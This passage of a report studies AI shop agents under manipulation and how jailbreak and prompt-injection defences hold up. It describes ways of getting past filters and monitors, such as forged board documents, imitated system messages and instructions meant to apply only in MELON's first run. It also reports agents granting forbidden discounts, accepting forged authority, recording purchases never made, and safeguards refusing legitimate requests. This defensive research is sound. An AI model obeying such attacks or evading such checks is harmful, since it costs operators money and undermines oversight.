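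In most of these runs, the researchers gave the agent the relevant policy documents. When the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had to find the rules itself among 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Having to search a long policy can therefore make an agent a good deal less safe, even before a customer starts to argue.

The agent could still read all of this evidence in the conversation. If the caller hangs up and starts again, the agent loses it unless the operator stores failed checks and refused requests with the customer's account and shows them to the agent next time.

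### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, have tried similar situations with real people. In Project Vend, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office from early 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately began trying to make it misbehave.

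Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, but Anthropic reported that staff talked it into offering many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. They also got some items free, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering codes, but it was offering them again within days.

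Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Users at each site usually tried to manipulate the agent several times a day. The agents gave discounts against explicit instructions. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet launched a promotion that sold $50 of store credit for $1. It then sold one customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and accepted some of the new credit as payment. All seven machines together had taken about $14,000 in sales. Questions about its finances later led the agent to ask Andon Labs for help, and it then cancelled the orders from its promotion, so the real loss was probably far smaller.

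Andon Labs found that reminding an agent to make a profit could counteract this for a while. The users were mostly technology workers who enjoyed the game, so a lamp shop shouldn't expect several attempts a day from its own customers. But these users were real people who could come back whenever they liked, which no simulation captures very well.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item and take payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) names these procedures among the most effective changes, and by the end of the phase the business rarely had a loss-making week.

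Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, who had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money in spite of the manager. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

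The improvement is hard to credit to any single change. Anthropic altered the model, tools and instructions together, but added no new defences against jailbreaks. It also says the staff had grown tired of haggling and moved on to other tricks. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius then seemed to confuse naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that the colleague had been elected head of the business.

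### The newsroom trials

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* took over a similar machine for three weeks. Its reporter Joanna Stern described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The older version of Claudius enforced its rules strictly when only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, before nearly 70 journalists joined.

One journalist spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine. Claudius then announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

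The newer version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the manager, refused price cuts for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story returned with forged company documents in which the board suspended the manager's authority and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its input contained so much accumulated conversation. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the models its ordinary users get. The shared channel made matters worse, but a shop can avoid that problem. Each customer on its website has a separate conversation, so one customer's pushing doesn't affect how the assistant treats the next. The agent's control over prices mattered even more. If the checkout had rejected any price below cost, the Soviet story and the forged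 documents would have produced odd messages but no sales at a loss.

A second newsroom was less successful in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, a later Andon Labs agent. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff. Models may well have become better at spotting forgeries, but most of the reported requests were for goods that many models would refuse to buy anyway, and the article doesn't mention anyone haggling over a price.

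Vendo did badly under a different kind of pressure, dozens of simultaneous requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and finally ordered everything the night before the event. Many users at once can therefore disrupt a service even when none of them is trying to cheat.

### Attackers that don't get tired

Most people would give up long before their 140th message, but a language model can keep going. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models to persuade nine other models to answer 70 harmful requests. Reasoning models can plan a conversation because they reason before they reply. After the initial instructions, the four models had ten turns per conversation and no human help.

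The paper's headline success rate of 97% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got the most harmful grade of answer from at least one target. It doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave such an answer to 2.9% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.4%, and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the weakest target gave such an answer to only 4.3%.

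The attackers also varied in effectiveness and persistence. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with 90% of the requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 succeeded with only 12.9%, partly because its messages kept revealing its strategy to the target. Some attackers stopped as soon as they had an answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept sending prompts for more detail.

These attacks were jailbreaks, and a model that resists them may still give in on prices. The agent that sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000 ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target in this experiment. For business rules, better evidence on automated attackers comes from CRAFT, the simulated customers in *TACT-Bench*, and OpenAI's GPT-Red, which got a vending machine agent to cut its prices sharply.

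Customers can also now have a model keep pushing for them at little cost. Suppose a model holds a conversation of 140 messages with the lamp shop's assistant, each 100 tokens long, and rereads the exchange before each of its 70 turns. It processes about 490,000 tokens, which costs about $5 at the earlier price of $10 per million, plus the cost of any private reasoning. Someone seeking a refund on a $400 lamp could afford dozens of such conversations. The shop would pay at least as much for its side of each.

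An attacker who wants a model to play the customer first has to find one that won't refuse. Pai and Xian avoided models such as Claude Fable 5 for their fraudulent caller because these often declined the role, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused to play the manipulative customer for Hashemi Rad and colleagues. But GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and inexpensive model, reliably played the fraudster in all of Pai and Xian's scenarios.

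## How well do prompts, filters and training hold against attackers who adapt?

Extra instructions and small filter models stop many casual attempts, but attackers who adapt usually get past them. Training a model against an attacker that keeps improving works much better, at least for the kinds of attack the training covers. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. For example, a customer might learn from the lamp shop's assistant that only a manager can approve large discounts, then come back claiming to be a manager.

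### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

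The developers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that improve by trial and error, in which the attacker proposes some text, finds out how close it came to working, and revises the best candidates. In one version, software calculated which changes to the text would help. In another, a language model learned from rewards for successful attacks. In a third, called search, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. In the fourth, people wrote the attacks.

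The tests were meant to show whether a determined attacker could beat each defence, regardless of the resources needed, so the attackers had a lot of help. The search could make 800 attempts at each scenario and received a filter's confidence score after each one. A visitor to a shop's website sees only the reply, so most shops will face less capable attackers than those in the tests.

The table covers seven of the defences and two of the models, both from 2025. The test was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which hostile text appears in material the agent reads. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard one. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

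| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
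| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, even with no added defence, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of cases. A shop that ran only the fixed attack would have thought the model was safe.

### Added instructions

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search-based attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested, all except GPT-5 Mini. A third defence, RPO, adds an instruction whose wording software has optimised to block known jailbreaks. The attacker that learned from rewards beat it 98% of the time.

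Spotlighting and sandwiching are based on the assumption that hostile text works by distracting the agent from the user's request. In some successful attacks, the text instead claimed that the agent had to complete an extra step before it could fulfil the request. Reminding the agent of the request doesn't show that this claim is false, and may give the agent a reason to take the step.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that added instructions made the models no more robust. Their results for GPT-5 Mini are a partial exception, since Spotlighting cut the attack search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be chance, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary between runs. The researchers also expect a larger search budget to beat GPT-5 Mini.

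In a public chat window the customer may be the attacker, so an operator would repeat its own rules instead of the customer's request. Repeating the rules helped protect IBM's simulated airline against a single attempt by CRAFT, but helped much less by the fourth attempt. Guo and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on the model. Repeating the higher-ranking instructions made GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After they trained the model to resist attacks, similar additions brought smaller gains in robustness and larger losses in ability, and some made it less robust.

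### Training on a fixed set of attacks

Three of the 12 defences train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for data. Circuit Breakers disrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce harmful content.

Only 2% of fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% of those found by the search. The attacker that learned from rewards succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Many of the successful attacks on these defences imitated system messages, a form of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied.

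Image recognition researchers had already encountered this problem. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Models became meaningfully more robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version during training. OpenAI later applied the same principle to language models.

### Filter models

Four of the defences are guardrails. Three of them, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers that their developers trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks. Google has published less detail about how the fourth, Model Armor, works.

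These filters failed because hostile text can look ordinary. Some of the texts that got through resembled routine office notes about a new record-keeping policy, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many genuine notes. PIGuard was the hardest of the four to beat, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and gave less protection.

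Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, because they are easy to add and need no change to the main model. But an operator can't assume that a skilled attacker will be detectable from repeated failed attempts. Anyone can download three of these four filters and practise against them in private, so the operator might see only the finished attack.

### Hidden tests

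The last two defences rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat it, the software assumes that the text contains instructions. The successful attacks redefined the assistant's task rather than telling the model to abandon it. A model asked to judge the mood of a message instead classified it as spam or normal mail, while the separate model still repeated the secret word correctly.

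MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. On the model Llama 3.3, the search got past MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how it worked, because some attacks happened to work only in the first run. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the method and wrote instructions meant to apply only in the first run.

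Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan in advance, because most of their attacks would certainly have failed against them. That protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

### What the contests add

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. They faced 40 challenges across ten models and five defences. Entrants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers didn't tell them which defence was in place. Between them, the entrants beat all 40 challenges.

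Both people and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three entrants who each attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Attackers could break a defence even when very few of their attempts worked. At most 0.3% of submissions succeeded against prompt sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, compared with 43.7% against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice of model generally made far more difference than the added defence. In several cases, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it, although this may only be because different people attempted the two versions.

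An earlier, larger contest had a similar outcome. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their assigned policies. More than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. When the researchers reused the best attacks, nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts.

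### Training against fresh attacks

*IH-Challenge*, published in March 2026, generates new attacks during training. Each training task has a simple rule in a high-ranking message, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a gap for a lower-ranking message. An attacking model drafts a message for the gap, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it based on the result. A program then checks whether the model in training followed the rule. The attacking model isn't trained, but its messages get harder to resist because the model it attacks steadily improves.

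Guo and colleagues, who ran the 16 tests reported earlier, also paid 127 people in the United States to attack versions of GPT-5 Mini from before and after this training. Participants could refine their attacks and earned a bonus for success. In the table, a task is one person's attempt to make one version of the model break one kind of rule. The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each reply for broken rules.

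| Version | Tasks in which the person succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

Even at a 7.1% success rate, a defence gives limited protection against a group. About 17 people worked on most combinations of rule and version. If each had an independent 7.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 71% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some rules were easier to break and successes would cluster on those.

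Checks like this monitor gave the trained model little or no benefit against fixed attacks. But when Guo and colleagues trained an attacker specifically to beat the model, the monitor considerably slowed the attacker's progress. Without it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. An operator's model stays the same between updates while attackers learn, so results from launch day may gradually come to overstate how well the model resists attack.

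The training made GPT-5 Mini's answers to ordinary questions slightly less likely to be preferred in comparisons and lowered its score on a measure of response style from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues also included tasks in which a harmless request looked forbidden, to discourage over-refusal. When they left those tasks out, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

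### GPT-Red

OpenAI went further with GPT-Red, which it described in July 2026, by training the attacker too. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the later training stages of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

In each round, software chooses a task, a defending model and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and submits one. The software rejects any attack that breaks the limits, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task with the text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, while the defender earns one for ignoring it and finishing the original task. Training updates both models.

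Early attackers that faced only one defender tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, which pushed the attacker to probe each one. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed on another, so an operator may have some protection against methods copied from other sites. However, Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that worked across several model families.

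Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of people, using a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the people in 13%, but GPT-Red could test drafts on the model first. The researchers don't claim it is better than people at everything, and people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate.

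OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all the fake-reasoning attacks, which had almost always succeeded against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Other changes OpenAI made between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 may explain some of the improvement, but such a large improvement against one kind of attack is hard to explain without the new training.

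In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of the training. Less than 4% of its attempts succeeded. These were indirect injections, so the figure is weak evidence about attacks that customers type into a chat window. GPT-Red's other attacks had also helped to train GPT-5.6, which further limits the result. GPT-5.6 withstood all the human attacks saved from the original contest, but nobody had adapted them to it.

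In a harder test, OpenAI kept the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks and some entire kinds of task out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Because OpenAI chose unusually effective attacks, ordinary customers would succeed less often. The results still suggest that robustness falls when both the attack and the setting are unfamiliar.

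GPT-Red practised on a simulation before successfully attacking the vending machine agent in OpenAI's office. The software enforced a minimum price of 50 cents, which was far too low to protect an expensive item. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and tests of new safeguards were under way in July 2026.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on attacks that take several turns, on images and on jailbreaks. The first gap matters most to a shop, because many customers who want a discount will argue for it over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows a matching weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5 in jailbreak tests with several turns, despite its large gains against prompt injection.

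### Filters for dangerous content

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have held up much better than the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. They protect against a narrow class of dangerous requests, mainly for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is and isn't acceptable in that field. A language model then produced many examples of both, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers, one that screens the user's message and another that checks the assistant's reply as it is generated and can stop it partway.

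*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and none succeeded. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less strict one. In automated tests, the new version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power.

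In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack this version. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Participants beat the classifiers, but only after about 3,700 hours of combined effort over several days.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) judges each reply in the context of the conversation. The first version judged replies without seeing the question, so it could miss harmful replies that looked harmless on their own. The new version also reduces computation by running a light check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more intensive one. Part of the checking uses the main model's internal activity, which is computed anyway. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and about 1% extra computation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing,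 no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

If these rates applied to the lamp shop's 100,000 conversations a month, the older system would wrongly turn away up to 380 and the newer one up to 50. The larger estimate of the shop's monthly bill is about $3,300, including use by freeloaders. The older system would add roughly $790 to that, and the newer one $33.

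A filter for discounts would probably do worse. Nerve agent instructions are recognisable however someone asks for them, and a lamp shop's honest customers never need them. But those customers often ask about discounts, and whether a 15% offer breaks the rules may depend on the order, the date and what a manager has approved. The tests also set different standards for a successful attack. Attackers had to get detailed answers to a whole set of questions to beat a constitutional classifier, but needed only one bad tool call to beat a filter in AgentDojo.

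### How much expert time does a jailbreak take?

The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for dangerous biological requests took about 10 minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

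The need for seven hours of expert work would deter someone who wants a free poem, and probably someone who wants a refund on a $400 lamp, but not a well-funded criminal. Once the expert publishes the method, others can use it without repeating that work. The institute's figures also cover a subject on which developers have concentrated their defences, so they don't show how long it takes to get a shop's assistant to break its rules.

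Developers now automate part of this search. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It continues to search after release and tries to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak.

Even with this much testing, people may disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a real jailbreak. Operators may face the same dispute over screenshots of their own assistants.

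### Results for models from late 2026

OpenAI's figures improved again with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections in tests based on GPT-Red. It resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of what it had been.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for off-topic requests, but it may be too high for a tool that can reveal customers' records if a crowd makes thousands of attempts. A limit enforced in code is therefore still worthwhile.

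Astra also did better than earlier models in multi-turn jailbreak conversations. The attacking models in this test could change tactics after each reply and were quite different from those OpenAI used in training, so the result is better evidence of general improvement than a test with familiar attackers would be. On a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI builds its jailbreak tests to be difficult, so Astra's failure rate would be much lower in normal use.

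Anthropic's results have also improved, although an automated attacker allowed 200 attempts still succeeded against Claude Opus 5 at least once in most scenarios. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test from Gray Swan, an outside security company. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1.

Stronger safeguards still turn away some legitimate users. According to the same document, Fable 5.1's filters will continue to block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refuses more legitimate ones in cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI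 lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model because it expects some blocks to be mistakes.

### Do developers' results carry over to a shop?

A developer's test results can help a shop choose a model, but the shop can't use them to predict how often its assistant will break the shop's rules. OpenAI's direct injection tests mostly use rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a password or always replying in a set format. Whether an assistant has followed a refund policy is harder to check, because the policy has exceptions and customers can lie about whether they qualify.

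GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time, but the model failed 36% of the *TACT-Bench* tests in which a customer used a false story and changed tactics. The 36% also includes refusals of permitted requests.

The system around the model may also differ. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so the tests can understate users' protection. But those safeguards mainly screen for subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would not flag an assistant's offer of a lamp at 80% off, because the offer isn't dangerous.

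The system prompt also matters. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without them. Operators who use the API have to write their own. Training can make these instructions more effective. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, the original model gave unsafe replies 6.6% of the time, and the model with *IH-Challenge* training did so 0.7% of the time.

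Operators also often choose smaller models or shorter reasoning to save money and time, while Wallace and colleagues tested theirs with a high level of reasoning. Model size alone is a poor guide to resistance. On one set of attacks delivered through search results and other tools, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%, the mid-priced Terra 94.6% and the cheapest version, Luna, 89.7%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed more often when attacks came through tools than through chat. A shop whose assistant reads reviews should therefore compare models on attacks planted in reviews as well as on customers' messages.

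The shop can make that comparison with its own rules. For example, it could have testers try 300 times to get an unauthorised discount from each of two models, using the same system prompt and tools, and let them change their approach after every refusal. If one model grants the discount 30 times and the other three times, the shop has a good reason to choose the second, regardless of the results in the developers' system cards.

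## How can operators catch and contain abuse after launch?

Operators can contain abuse after launch by making each further attempt take the user more time or effort, and by quickly switching off a tool once someone has found a way to misuse it. These controls reduce the number of attempts a person can make and the damage a successful one can do, but they don't make the model any harder to manipulate.

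### Controls that act on a user over time

| Control | What it costs an attacker | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on messages per visitor | Fifty different stories take days instead of an hour | New sessions or accounts, and groups who share methods |
| Limit on tokens per visitor | Coding tasks and long arguments run out partway | The same |
| Spending limit for the whole service | Free use stops for everyone at a fixed total | Nothing restores the service that day, but an attacker can use up the limit on purpose |
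| Limit on blocked attempts | Failed attempts use up a small allowance | New sessions, and practice on another site that uses the same model |
| Sign-in before sensitive actions | The attacker needs an account, and perhaps a real order | Stolen or purchased accounts |
| Hand-over to staff | The attacker has to wait, then convince a person who can ask for evidence | A second try by phone or email with a different employee |
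| Suspension | The attacker loses the account and its history | A new account |
| Switch for one tool or the whole assistant | The attack stops for everyone | Any other channel that offers the same function |

A message limit alone does little to control costs, because one message can ask for a very long answer. NHIMG, a publisher on identity security, recommends combining the limit with a cap on answer length and an estimate of each request's cost. Suppose the lamp shop allows each visitor 100,000 tokens a day, enough for two conversations of ten turns. The maximum monthly cost from the 50 people using the coding tool would then fall from $30,000 to $1,500, but it could return to $30,000 if each of them obtained 20 identities.

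How well a rate limit works depends on how the software identifies a visitor. The chatbot vendor ChatLab counts messages from one device and one browser window, according to its help page *Rate limits*. This stops one visitor from using up another's allowance, but a determined visitor can presumably change devices. *Limitation to user usage* (2026), a request on the IBM Ideas Portal, describes an Italian university that wanted to limit tokens per student and feared attacks by a bot. Its students didn't sign in, so the request proposed identifying the conversation instead, but a bot can easily start another.

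Network addresses last longer than sessions, but a whole university may share one. The open-source chat program LibreChat records violations, such as sending messages too fast, and temporarily bans the account and its address when the user's score gets too high. LibreChat's *Automated Moderation* warns that the system is meant for one or a few bad actors, not a flood of traffic.

Stronger identity checks make new accounts harder to open. According to Okta, which sells identity software, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie, as AI companies tried to stop fraudulent sign-ups. A lamp shop would lose customers if it asked for a passport. It could instead let anyone ask about lamps but require a login and a paid order for refunds, so an attacker who signed up with a new email address would still need a new order.

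Limits should also apply to the order, whichever channel the customer uses. If the assistant refuses a refund and the customer then phones, the employee who answers should see the refusal and the account the customer gave.

An off switch is useful only if someone is there to use it, and the British shop's chatbot ran overnight, when the owner was presumably away. Software can detect a simple sign of trouble, such as an unusual number of refunds in an hour, and turn off the refund tool while the assistant keeps answering questions.

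### Why most alarms are false

Many operators also want a detector that flags hostile messages as they arrive. Suppose the lamp shop's 100,000 monthly conversations contain a million messages, 1,000 of them hostile. A detector that catches 90% of the hostile messages raises 900 correct alarms. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 messages, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are correct.

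In general, let *a* be the share of messages that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless messages it flags. The share of alarms that are right is

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, catching more of them hardly changes this figure. Even a detector that caught every attack would be right in only about 9% of its alarms. Lowering *f* or checking only where attacks are more common helps far more. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same rates and recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions.

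The table compares several ways of using such a detector. In the third row, a slower second check examines only the messages that the detector flagged. It confirms 90% of the real attacks among them and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. The last row assumes 400 genuine refund requests and 20 hostile ones a month.

| What the operator checks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
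|---|---|---|---|
| Every message, 1% of harmless ones flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Every message, 0.1% of harmless ones flagged | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| The 10,890 flagged messages, with a second check | 810 | 200 | 80% |
| Refund requests only, 1% of harmless ones flagged | 18 | 4 | 82% |

Real detectors also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two detectors that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. When one message in ten was an attack, 89% of the better detector's alarms were right. When one in a thousand was an attack, 7% of its alarms were right, compared with 4% of the other detector's.

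The share of a detector's alerts that are correct also depends on how closely the harmless traffic resembles attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors on records of agents at work. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its alerts were right 11.7% of the time when all the harmless cases were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. A vendor's figure is therefore of little use to a shop unless the vendor tested on messages like those the shop receives.

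If the lamp shop suspended every user who set off an alarm, it would act on about eleven honest messages for each hostile one. Refusing a message does less harm, because the customer can rephrase it, but wrong refusals can still be too disruptive. *PromptShield* (2025) examined a filter that caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless messages, and doubted that any provider would want to deploy it.

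Sending every alarm to staff is also expensive, since reviewing 10,890 alarms at 30 seconds each would take about 91 hours a month. An automated second check at five cents per message would cost about $545 for the flagged messages, compared with $50,000 for all messages. But the two checks together would catch 81% of attacks instead of 90%.

The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Shire and Kim found that their better detector gave near-certain scores to most of the harmless messages it wrongly flagged, so a stricter threshold would still have flagged them. Another small filter trained on similar attacks might make the same errors. A larger model that can read the whole conversation, or a rule that checks the customer's order history, is more likely to correct them.

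### Counting attempts within a session

Hostile users tend to set off several alarms, which gives the operator better evidence than any single message. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Gandalf the Red*, using data from a public game run by their employer, the security company Lakera. Players try to make a language model reveal a secret password, and the defences get stronger at each level. Players must enter the correct password to advance, so the game records which attacks worked and nobody has to judge the replies. In a version that ran for about five weeks in late 2024, some 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts.

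The researchers treat attackers and honest users as separate groups and score a defence by

*V* = (1 − *λ*)*Q* + *λR*

Here *Q* is security, measured as the share of attackers who never succeed. *R* is usefulness, measured as the share of honest users who finish a session without being blocked. The operator chooses *λ*, a number from 0 to 1, according to how much it values usefulness.

The researchers applied the formula to a word filter, a model that checked each exchange, and a long set of protective instructions. They tested these defences on players' final prompts, leaving out those that a short instruction already stopped, and on 60 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, such as a request for tips on protecting a password. A strict rule, which blocked a prompt if any of the three defences rejected it, stopped 87% of the attacks but let through only 62% of the harmless prompts. A lenient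 rule, which blocked a prompt only if all three rejected it, stopped 15% of the attacks and let through 99% of the harmless prompts. If security and usefulness have equal weight, the strict rule scores 0.75 and the lenient rule 0.57. If usefulness gets three quarters of the weight, the lenient rule scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.68.

Pfister and colleagues then examined the attacks in which none of the three defences had flagged the winning prompt. They replayed the players' earlier prompts from the same sessions and counted how many were blocked. Ending a session after three blocks by the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

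This was a replay, so the players didn't know that failures would count against them. An attacker who knew could start a new session after two blocks. The game's models were also from 2024 or earlier, and a customer who lies to get a refund may never trigger an alarm. The 75% is therefore better evidence that attackers leave detectable signs than a forecast of how many a shop would stop.

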